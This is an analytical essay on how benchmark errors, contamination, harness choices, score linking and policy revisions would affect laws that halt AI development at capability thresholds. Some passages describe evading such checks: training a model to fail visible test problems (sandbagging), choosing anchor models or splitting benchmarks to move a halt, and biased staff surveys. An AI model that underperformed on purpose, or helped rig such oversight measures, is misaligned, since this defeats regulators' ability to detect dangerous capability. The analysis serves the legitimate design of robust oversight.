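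The final count was higher still, with errors found in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch addressed these errors in a second version released on 12 June. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43. Two of the remaining problems are public, so the published scores cover the other 41.

Suppose a law had frozen Tier 4 in its original version, with 48 scored problems and a threshold of 90%. Assume that all 19 faulty problems were among those 48 and that correct answers to them were always marked wrong. A model that answered every problem correctly would then have scored 29 out of 48, or 60%. (If the two public problems were among those corrected, the ceiling would be 65%.) GPT-6 Astra's score on the corrected version corresponds to 40 of 41 problems, but under these assumptions the model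 could not have triggered the halt. A threshold of 50% could have been reached, but only by solving 24 of the 29 sound problems, or 83%.

Epoch's results fit the assumption that the errors mostly lowered scores. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrected version gave similar rankings but higher scores across the board. The best evidence on a single model is less reliable. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's article that draws partly on a secondary leaderboard, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% before the correction and 72.5% after it. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75% for the corrected version.

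The corrections alone do not easily explain a rise that large. A score of 35% is 17 problems out of 48. Removing seven problems that GPT-5.5 had failed would, by itself, have raised its score to 17 out of 41, or 41%. The rest of the increase would require about a dozen more correct answers, and Epoch corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. Either GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them or something else differed between the two runs. Even so, a rule with a 50% threshold that automatically adopted each new version would probably have halted work on GPT-5.5 because of a correction to the test.

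Even the original version changed while it was in use. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that in November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens because they were increasingly running out. It reran only a selection of recent, strong models. In January 2026 it fixed a grading error and a faulty problem statement. Each of the 48 problems was worth about two points, so these fixes raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score by about four. A strict freeze would have forbidden all of these changes.

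### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI funded FrontierMath. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. Epoch may test any model on those problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. In the original Tier 4, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 scored problems and their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20.

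The held-out problems allow a check for contamination. If OpenAI had trained its models on the problems it could see, they should do better on those than on the rest. On Tier 4, both models tested did worse on the visible problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of them and 50% of the held-out ones, which Epoch AI calls "no evidence of over-fitting" in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the visible problems, by 52% to 42%. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant, but with groups as small as 28 and 20 problems, the check could easily miss a modest effect.

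Under a halt rule, a regulator would have to worry about the opposite kind of cheating. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could train its model to fail the visible problems. The model would then do worse on those than on the held-out ones, as OpenAI's models did on Tier 4. OpenAI had no such motive, because no halt depended on these scores, and the held-out problems may have been easier. But a regulator who saw that gap would want to examine the problems, and OpenAI could refuse to allow this for the core set.

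### What a 90% threshold on SWE-bench Verified would have measured

In a SWE-bench task, a model receives a description of a software problem and the code from before the problem was fixed. It writes a fix, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI built the Verified set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark and keeping 500.

Many faulty tasks survived that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks the tests required particular implementation details, in 26 they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and 7 had other problems. The tests for one task import a function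 called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

If a law had frozen this suite with a threshold of 90%, a model would have to pass 450 of the 500 tasks to trigger the halt. If no model can solve the 82 flawed tasks from their descriptions alone, and the other 418 are sound, a model that solves every sound task scores 83.6%. To reach the threshold, it must also pass 32 flawed tasks, either by guessing what the hidden tests require or by having seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82, a model that passed them and every sound task would pass 449 tasks, one short of the threshold.

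Contamination probably explains some of those passes. The tests for one task, drawn from the software Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. While solving it, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had perhaps been added around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe models from three companies for memorised tasks. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the substance of real fixes from short prompts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its fix from the task's ID alone.

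Reaching the frozen threshold would therefore have depended on both skill at fixing software and knowledge of how 12 projects had changed. A developer that carefully filtered those projects out of its training data might have stayed near 83.6% however capable its model became, while a less careful rival could have triggered the halt.

The assumptions are rough, because a strong model can sometimes guess a missing name from a project's conventions. Some of the 418 tasks may also be flawed. OpenAI audited tasks that o3 often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. Whoever chooses which tasks to audit can influence the date of a halt, since correcting overly strict tests brings it forward and correcting lenient ones postpones it.

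Deleting the 82 flawed tasks could have a large effect on scores. The best model in February scored 80.9%, passing about 404 tasks. Its score would have risen to 97% if it had passed none of the flawed tasks, or to 89% if it had passed 31 of them.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark used to test its own models. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers stop too. If a halt rule had relied on those scores, OpenAI would in effect have been recommending the removal of a test that could halt its own work. On the evidence, it was still right about the benchmark. It published task names, tests and model outputs that outsiders can compare with public code, and it included evidence against its own model. The errors it found had mostly lowered scores, so correcting them would have brought a halt closer. Epoch also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in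 September 2026.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but it retracted that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. One review found 200 broken tasks among the 731 in the public set, and another found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, a larger known share than in SWE-bench Verified.

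The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, but no model could have scored much above 70% if every broken task had rejected correct answers. If OpenAI's estimate is right, the top-scoring model must have passed at least 75 broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers chose this issue most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks. A halt triggered by a SWE-bench Pro score could therefore have come too early for some models and too late for others.

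Contamination may have an even larger effect in cybersecurity, where a halt rule would matter more. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. The consultancy noze reports in its review, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, that the score drops to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The model may have learned about the old vulnerabilities in training, but the rebuilt tasks may also be harder.

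Epoch's newest test uses questions that nobody has answered, so it has no answer key that could leak or contain errors. The questions come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that 652 of the 1,217 Erdős problems in the main online catalogue remain unsolved. But such a test is hard to keep fixed, because once someone publishes a solution, later models can learn it.

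### ARC-AGI-3: one set of tasks, two scores

Even if a rule fixes every task in a test, the score can change with the harness, the software used to run the model on the test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the benchmark's standard interface and 99.9% under another harness. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the second harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the information available to it as it works.

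With a threshold of 90%, the same model on the same tasks would trigger a halt under one harness but not under the other. The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats all developers alike. The other better shows what GPT-6 Astra can do with software built to suit it, which a rule meant to prevent danger should take into account. But OpenAI would have less reason to provide such features if a high score could stop its work.

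Freezing the harness along with the tasks would remove the ambiguity, but a frozen harness becomes outdated too. Developers keep finding better ways to give models tools and memory, and users will have those improvements even if the official test doesn't include them. The official score would then increasingly understate what the model can do in practice, and the halt would come too late.

### Measuring saturation

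A rule could keep its test frozen until the test stopped being informative and only then allow a replacement. That requires a definition of saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose an index based on the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best model's score, s₅:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, their estimate of how much it could vary by chance. For a benchmark with *n* tasks, they approximate it as follows:

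SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√*n*]

The index approaches 1 when the gap between the top and fifth models' scores is small compared with the noise. They use √*n* instead of *n*, the number of tasks, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. If the top model scores 95% and the fifth 92% on a benchmark with 400 tasks, the standard error is 7.8 points and the index is 0.86, which they class as high.

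If the same two models scored 30% and 27%, the index would be 0.96, which counts as very high even though the models fail most of the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because the scores are close together but far from the test's ceiling, and they acknowledge that the two conditions are hard to tell apart in practice. A halt rule with a 60% threshold would have been triggered in the first case but not in the second, where replacing the test would discard a trigger that might still work.

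Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks, and older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better. Keeping the test data private made little difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. It is consistent with what happened on FrontierMath Tier 4, which models saturated even though most of its problems were secret.

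The saturation index would be a poor basis for an automatic rule on retiring tests. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √*n* with *n*, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band out of five. If a law let maintainers replace a test once its saturation was "high", whether a test qualified would often depend on the choice of exponent.

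### Recovering information from a saturated test

Two models that get every answer right may not have worked equally well. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) attempts to use that difference. The researchers simulated saturation by taking tasks that the three strongest models of one half-year had all solved and collecting transcripts of later models solving them. They then tried to predict how well the later models would do on harder tasks, using only the correct solutions.

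The best method used a language model to compare transcripts in pairs and judge which showed more ability. Across 16 models, it reduced the prediction error by a factor of 5.3 compared with a baseline that used only the saturated scores and assigned every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. That baseline was easy to beat, but three other methods, including one that scored each transcript separately, did not do significantly better.

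Using a language model to judge transcripts could solve part of the problem of lifting a halt tied to a frozen suite, because a regulator could keep the old tasks and still estimate how far a new model's abilities exceeded them. But the judging model would become part of the test version, and replacing it could change the estimates.

The method also failed when a new kind of model appeared. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025. In mathematics and science, pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods studied. A halt rule would be needed most during a sudden advance, but one that relied on such estimates could miss it.

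The method also depends on what developers disclose. Without the models' written reasoning, its error rose three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. Companies with closed models do not consistently provide that reasoning, so the researchers mainly used open-weight reasoning models. To use the method, a regulator would need a legal right to the full transcripts.

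## The Epoch Capabilities Index: putting old and new tests on one scale

Freezing a test preserves its errors, but revising it can change the level of ability at which development halts. A third option is to revise the test and convert the threshold at the same time, so that the new number in the rule stands for the same ability as the old one. Examination boards have long done something similar. If this year's paper is harder than last year's, they might lower the pass mark from 60 to 54.

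This conversion is called linking, and it needs an anchor, something measured under both versions. In schools the anchor is often a set of questions that appears on both tests. For AI it can also be a model, because a model can take both tests without tiring or remembering the first. METR's rescoring of old models on TH1.1 produced such anchors. In the halt formula's terms, linking estimates the function *f* that turns an old score into a new one, and the rule then replaces the threshold T with *f*(T).

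Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as a single scale of general capability that links 41 benchmarks. No halt depends on the index, but it shows how well linking works on real AI tests.

### How overlapping results produce one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind the index. Google DeepMind funded the work and two of its researchers are co-authors, though Epoch AI says that it holds full rights over the index. Each AI model *m* has a capability C, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D and a slope α:

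score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points.

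Solving the formula for capability gives C = D + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/α, where *p* is the score, which can be used to convert a threshold from one test to another. Suppose a rule halts development at 80% on ARC-AGI, which corresponds to a capability of 152. A model at 152 should score about 63% on WeirdML, so a legislature that switched to WeirdML would need to lower its threshold to 63% to halt development at the same capability. If it kept 80%, development would not halt until capability reached about 163. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, keeping the 80% threshold would delay the halt by about nine months.

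Nobody can observe the capabilities, difficulties and slopes directly, so a program searches for the values that together best reproduce all the published scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Overlap between the tests that different models have taken partly makes up for the missing scores. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, their results on B help to place A and C on the same scale. To ensure enough overlap, Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on fewer than four benchmarks.

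The scale has no natural zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty goes up by ten, or if every capability and difficulty doubles while the slopes halve. Whoever builds the scale therefore has to fix two values. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old and easy language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A threshold of 160 on the index would be above GPT-5 by half the distance between those two models.

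Psychometricians have a stricter model, named after Georg Rasch, in which every question has the same slope. The Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* associates it with "test-free measurement". When the slopes are equal, subtracting one AI model's log-odds of success from another's cancels the difficulty, so the gap between them is the same on every test. Epoch lets slopes differ because some benchmarks separate AI models more sharply than others. As a result, every conversion also depends on an estimated slope.

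### A worked example

Suppose a rule sets its threshold at 1.5 on an old test, and the maintainers introduce a new one. Three models take both. They score 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale and −1.0, 0.2 and 1.4 on the new. Each step of 1 on the old scale is a step of 1.2 on the new, so the conversion is:

new = 1.2 × old − 1.0

The old threshold of 1.5 becomes 0.8. Dropping any one of the three anchors would not change this value, because all three lie exactly on the line and any two determine it.

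Real anchors never fit this well. Suppose the strongest model had seen some of the new tasks in training and scores 1.7 instead of 1.4. The maintainers can fit a least-squares line to all three models, or leave one out and use the other two. The last column gives each new threshold's value on the old scale under the original, uncontaminated conversion.

| Anchors used | Conversion | New threshold | Meaning on the old scale |
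|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.35 × old − 1.05 | 0.975 | 1.65 |
| Without the weakest model | 1.5 × old − 1.3 | 0.95 | 1.63 |
| Without the middle model | 1.35 × old − 1.0 | 1.025 | 1.69 |
| Without the strongest model | 1.2 × old − 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.50 |

Maintainers who knew about the contamination would leave out the strongest model and get a threshold of 0.8. Those who did not know, or who preferred a later halt, could set it as high as 1.025 and defend every step of the calculation.

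On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so going from 1.5 to 1.69 takes about four months. They also fitted a conversion from capability to METR's time horizon, in which an increase of 0.19 units doubles the horizon. Choosing a different anchor could therefore change a time-horizon limit from one month to two.

### What has to hold for the threshold to keep its meaning

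Linking an old test to a new one preserves the halt only if both tests measure the same ability, the anchors are uncontaminated, the old models are still available, and the threshold lies within the range the anchors cover.

Two AI tests seldom measure exactly the same ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which tests how well models interpret images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. If maintainers replaced a coding test with an image test and used Claude models to link the two, the new test would look harder than if they had used Gemini models, and the converted threshold would be lower. A single capability number for each model still predicts most results fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

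A general index can also miss the ability a rule targets. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. A limit of 158 would stop that model if the rule used the mathematics index, but not if it used the general one.

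New capabilities cause more trouble, because older models may lack them altogether. GPT-2 is substantially more capable than the original GPT, but Ho and colleagues point out that both would score 0% on FrontierMath. Two anchors that score differently on the old test but both score zero on the new one provide almost no information about how the scales relate. If developers taught models to attack computer networks and the maintainers added tasks to test this, every earlier model might be useless as an anchor for those tasks. The maintainers could still calculate a conversion from the tasks that older models can do, but it would provide no information about the ability that prompted the revision.

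Contamination distorts the link whenever it affects one version of a test more than the other. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that major developers had publicly reported, and so might have trained for, with benchmarks that none had reported. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, which is less than three months of progress and could be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring about the average model, but a halt threshold may depend on only two or three anchors, and in the worked example one bad anchor moved the threshold by four months.

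Once a company retires a model, nobody outside the company can run it on a new test, which may be why METR reused some of its oldest scores. A developer that expects a halt could even decide which anchors remain by choosing which models to keep online. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can store a copy. But Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, so these models may be the least reliable anchors. They also trail the best models. In Epoch's table from early September 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 157.3, five points below Claude Fable 5.

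Two sets of test results cannot be usefully linked if they have too few results in common. Anthropic runs its own version of the index on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because the two datasets are only sparsely connected.

The range condition is the hardest for a halt rule to meet. Until the halt occurs, no known model has reached the threshold, so every anchor lies below it and the maintainers must extend the line past the data. In the worked example, an old threshold of 3 converts to anything from 2.6 to 3.2, depending on which anchor they leave out. That spread is more than twice as wide as the spread for a threshold of 1.5, which lies between the anchors.

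Epoch's uncertainty estimates show the same pattern. GPT-5's score has no uncertainty because it is fixed at 150. In the September table, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores almost the same as GPT-5, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scores about 12 points higher.

Very hard tasks could serve as anchors above the threshold, but their difficulty is hard to estimate from current models' scores. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them. If a legislature defined its limit as the capability needed to score 50% on such a benchmark, the overestimate would delay the halt.

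### Published scores that moved

Because the program fits all the data together, a new result for one model can change the score of another. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that values "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed". Comparing an early edition of the index, which used 39 benchmarks and 147 models, with the September 2026 table gives an idea of the size of these shifts.

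| Model | Early edition | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 111.7 | 109.7 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | 137.5 | +1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 | +4.4 |

Most of these changes are small, but Kimi K2's score rose by the equivalent of nearly five months of progress at the recent rate. A halt at 140 would have applied to it in the later edition but not in the earlier one. The early scores of Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lie outside the 90% intervals that Epoch later gave for those models. Requiring a model to exceed the threshold by a margin of error would therefore not fully protect against revisions.

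A change in procedure explains part of the difference. The early edition listed a model's reasoning settings separately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 142.5 is for a setting with a large reasoning budget. AIgazine reports that Epoch now takes each model's best result across all settings. This change explains less of the difference for Kimi K2, which the early edition listed in only one setting. Epoch may have added new results for Kimi K2, or results for other models may have changed its score.

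The same change seems to have affected one of the fixed points. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gave the score of 150 at launch to GPT-5 at its medium setting. The September table gives 150 to GPT-5 without naming a setting. If the score now refers to GPT-5's best results, it represents a different level of performance under the same number and model name.

Suppose the calculation puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0, GPT-5 at 10 and a new model at 15, before Epoch converts these values to a scale that fixes the first two models at 130 and 150. The new model scores 130 + 20 × 15/10, or 160. If better results raise GPT-5 to 10.5 and nothing else changes, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the new model drops to 158.6. A rule that halts development at 160 would no longer apply to the new model, although its own results are the same. Epoch's "rough plan" at launch was to keep the two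 fixed scores as it added benchmarks, but it also says it may revisit them.

Rankings at the top can change within weeks. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported index scores of 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. By early September, Fable 5 had 162.5, Opus 5 had 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.1. Their intervals overlap almost completely, so the new order means little scientifically. But by September Opus 5 would have breached a 160-point limit that it had met in July.

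### A replacement rule written in advance

Epoch decides when to add a benchmark, but a rule could settle this beforehand. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) gives an example in which a benchmark is replaced once models solve more than 90% of it. The old and new benchmarks then run side by side for 90 days, and the two series are chained as in a price index.

Statisticians chain a price index when a product disappears from shops. They record the prices of the old product and its successor in the same month, then apply the successor's later percentage changes to the old series. If the series is at 120 when a new phone costs $500, and the phone's price later rises to $550, the series rises 10% to 132.

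The same method is riskier with test scores. Suppose that during the overlap the best model solves 92% of the old benchmark and 23% of the new one. One point on the new benchmark then counts as four on the old, and a later model that solves 46% of the new benchmark reaches 184 on the chained series. If the maintainers had instead used a model that solves 84% of the old benchmark and 12% of the new one, each new point would count as seven and the later model would reach 322. Ratios between scores lack the clear meaning that ratios between prices have, because a price has a true zero, while a score of 0% means only that every task was too hard.

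Barr built the index to help investors and company strategists compare how far firms have adopted AI, and applied it to 14 public companies. An error in a chain might lead a fund to overpay for a firm, but in a halt rule the same error could stop an industry before it reaches the threshold or fail to stop it afterward.

The 90% condition would also need changes. It suits an index of many benchmarks better than a single benchmark, because models may pass a single benchmark's halt threshold long before they solve 90% of its tasks. If errors really capped scores on the original FrontierMath Tier 4 at around 60%, the condition would have kept that broken test in use indefinitely.

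Ninety days should at least provide enough anchors, since Epoch's table lists 20 models released between 1 June and 2 August 2026, with scores from 143 to 162. The larger risk is that errors accumulate over repeated links. If a benchmark lasts about a year, five years require five links. If each link has an independent error of about one index point, the combined error is about 2.2 points (√5). If the maintainers always err in the same direction, perhaps because every new benchmark favours the newest models, the errors add up to five points, or more than four months of progress.

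### The choices that remain

Requiring maintainers to link new tests to old ones would remove the simplest way for them to change the rule without saying so. They could no longer replace easy tasks with hard ones and leave the threshold at 60, because they would have to publish the score conversion and the anchors it relies on. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic. Epoch makes its code public, and at launch it planned to let users choose their own subsets of benchmarks and see how the scores change.

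Someone would still have to choose the anchor models. A legislature could name them when it passes the rule, but once those models are too weak for the new tests, the link will need models that did not exist when the rule was passed. The legislature could also require maintainers to repeat the calculation with each anchor left out in turn and publish the range of thresholds. In the worked example, the thresholds range from 0.8 to 1.025, and a regulator would have to explain its choice within that range.

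Maintainers would also choose the statistical model, often without clear guidance from the data. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the two fitted about equally well, but they can give different thresholds. A score of 90% on ARC-AGI corresponds to an index value of 155.9 on the curve, but 153.0 on a straight line with the same midpoint and the same steepness there. The best models would reach the lower value more than two months earlier. Epoch has since replaced the paper's least-squares fit with a Bayesian one.

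Scores also depend on how maintainers divide the data into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions and answers are the same. A maintainer could therefore raise a developer's score by splitting a benchmark on which its models do well, or lower it by splitting one on which they do badly.

A longer overlap brings in more anchors, including stronger ones closer to the threshold, but it also keeps a worn-out test in force while models improve. At the recent rate, the best models gain about 3.5 index points in 90 days. If the maintainers can choose to open the 90-day window a week before or a week after a major model is released, they can decide whether that model becomes an anchor.

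## Anthropic and OpenAI: the tested company revises the test

Anthropic and OpenAI could lose a great deal when one of their models crosses a capability threshold, whereas Epoch gains nothing when its index moves a model over one. Each company sets the thresholds for its own models in a policy it wrote, chooses how to measure those capabilities, runs the measurements and may change any of this. Neither policy halts development on a score alone, and crossing a threshold mostly obliges the company to add safeguards and publish reports. But in November 2026 both companies acknowledged that they had reached a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so their conduct shows how developers use these powers when a threshold is close.

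### Anthropic's threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the RSP's threshold for automated research and development (R&D). One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings what "one would see in two years at baseline".

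A doubling counts only if the pace is twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The threshold also applies when Anthropic expects a doubling that has not yet happened.

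The number in the rule is a ratio:

acceleration = current rate of progress / baseline rate ≥ 2

In the halt formula, the ratio is the score and 2 is the threshold, T. The version, *v*, includes the index that measures progress, the baseline, the models counted and the method of fitting a trend to them. Anthropic can change any of these while keeping the threshold at 2.

### From five tasks to a rate of progress

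The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* records an early version of the test that was much more like an exam. A model reached a "yellow line" if it succeeded on at least half of five tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. It passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 7% success rate has a 52% chance of doing so if the attempts are independent, so this lenient scoring made an early warning more likely.

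Even then, the test was separate from the threshold. The threshold in Anthropic's policy was the ability to do a "wide range" of advanced software engineering tasks, as *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* also records, and the five tasks were one way to check for that ability. A participant in the discussion concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy but might have used a bad test.

Anthropic changed the consequences of crossing a threshold more than it changed the test. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 (version 2.2) required safeguards to be in place before the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the earlier pledge to pause when safeguards fell short. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations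 that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company feared that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset by the move away from hard commitments. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair reply to the charge of bad faith, but it also means that the old pledge to pause bound Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agreed to it.

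Version 3.0 described the acceleration threshold as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified the wording. According to the update text, as reproduced by the website AI for Less Suffering, readers could have taken the phrase to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, while Anthropic meant the rate of progress itself. Anthropic called the update minor and said it did not significantly change the policy's substance.

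A researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for training runs, so productivity can double long before the rate of progress does. Anthropic's staff were already reporting productivity gains of about that size. The company could therefore have been at the threshold in the spring if the test measured productivity, but it had months left if the test measured the rate of progress. The rate of progress is the better measure of the danger and is probably what Anthropic had meant from the start, but the company didn't need anyone outside it to agree to the clarification.

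The baseline also became harder to check. Readers can look up the progress made between 2018 and 2024, which was the earlier baseline. The current definition uses the progress Anthropic would expect if AI had not contributed significantly, which can only be estimated.

Version 3.4 of the policy was the fifth in less than five months. Tech Jacks Solutions, which tracked the first four, advises any business whose contract with Anthropic refers to the policy to check which version the contract cites.

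### When automated tests stopped working

With each major model, companies publish a system card, which reports test results and risks. For some time Anthropic could show that a model was below the R&D threshold by pointing to certain tasks it failed, but that argument weakened as models began to pass them. In one system card, quoted in a thread by the forum user wunan, Anthropic acknowledged that all of its AI R&D tests were close to saturation. By February 2026, the company still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that "confidently ruling this out is becoming difficult" (quoted in TraeAI's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*).

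Anthropic came to rely partly on surveys asking employees how much more productive the models made them, and their estimates rose quickly. The card in wunan's thread gives a median gain of 2 times for heavy users. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a reported fourfold gain from Claude Mythos and calls a true fourfold speed-up of all staff work very unlikely. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model put their gain at about 12 times, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

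Those last answers came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR later saw the results and treated them as very loose evidence. If a halt had depended on these polls, employees would also have known that a high answer could stop their own project.

METR had already criticised the surveys in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report from February. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion about R&D risk. It thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before being able to do it alone. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative, an error that can matter in a small sample.

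The company also has more control over the scoring with a survey than with a task suite. It decides whom to ask, how to word the question and how to treat blank answers. An outsider can at least rerun the program that checks the answers in a task suite.

### How the acceleration figure moves

By autumn, attention had shifted to the pace of progress. Anthropic measures it with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To detect an acceleration, the company fits one straight line to the scores before a break and another to the scores after it, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Dividing the second slope by the first gives the acceleration.

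Several such figures appeared within a few months.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's calculation from one indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, 5 November | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
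| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

Most of these numbers are close to 2, and small choices decide on which side of it they fall.

METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025. With the same recent progress, the figure would be 2.0 instead of 1.9 if progress in the baseline period had been 5% slower, and about 1.65 if it had been 15% faster. According to Infobae, METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without AI's help, so if some earlier period was faster, the threshold is further away than it appears from the 1.9 figure.

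The figure rose in the autumn, from 1.7 in the Haiku card to METR's 1.9. Infobae attributes the rise to the addition of new models that Anthropic had not released. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express reports that their training ended in July, August–September and September–October.

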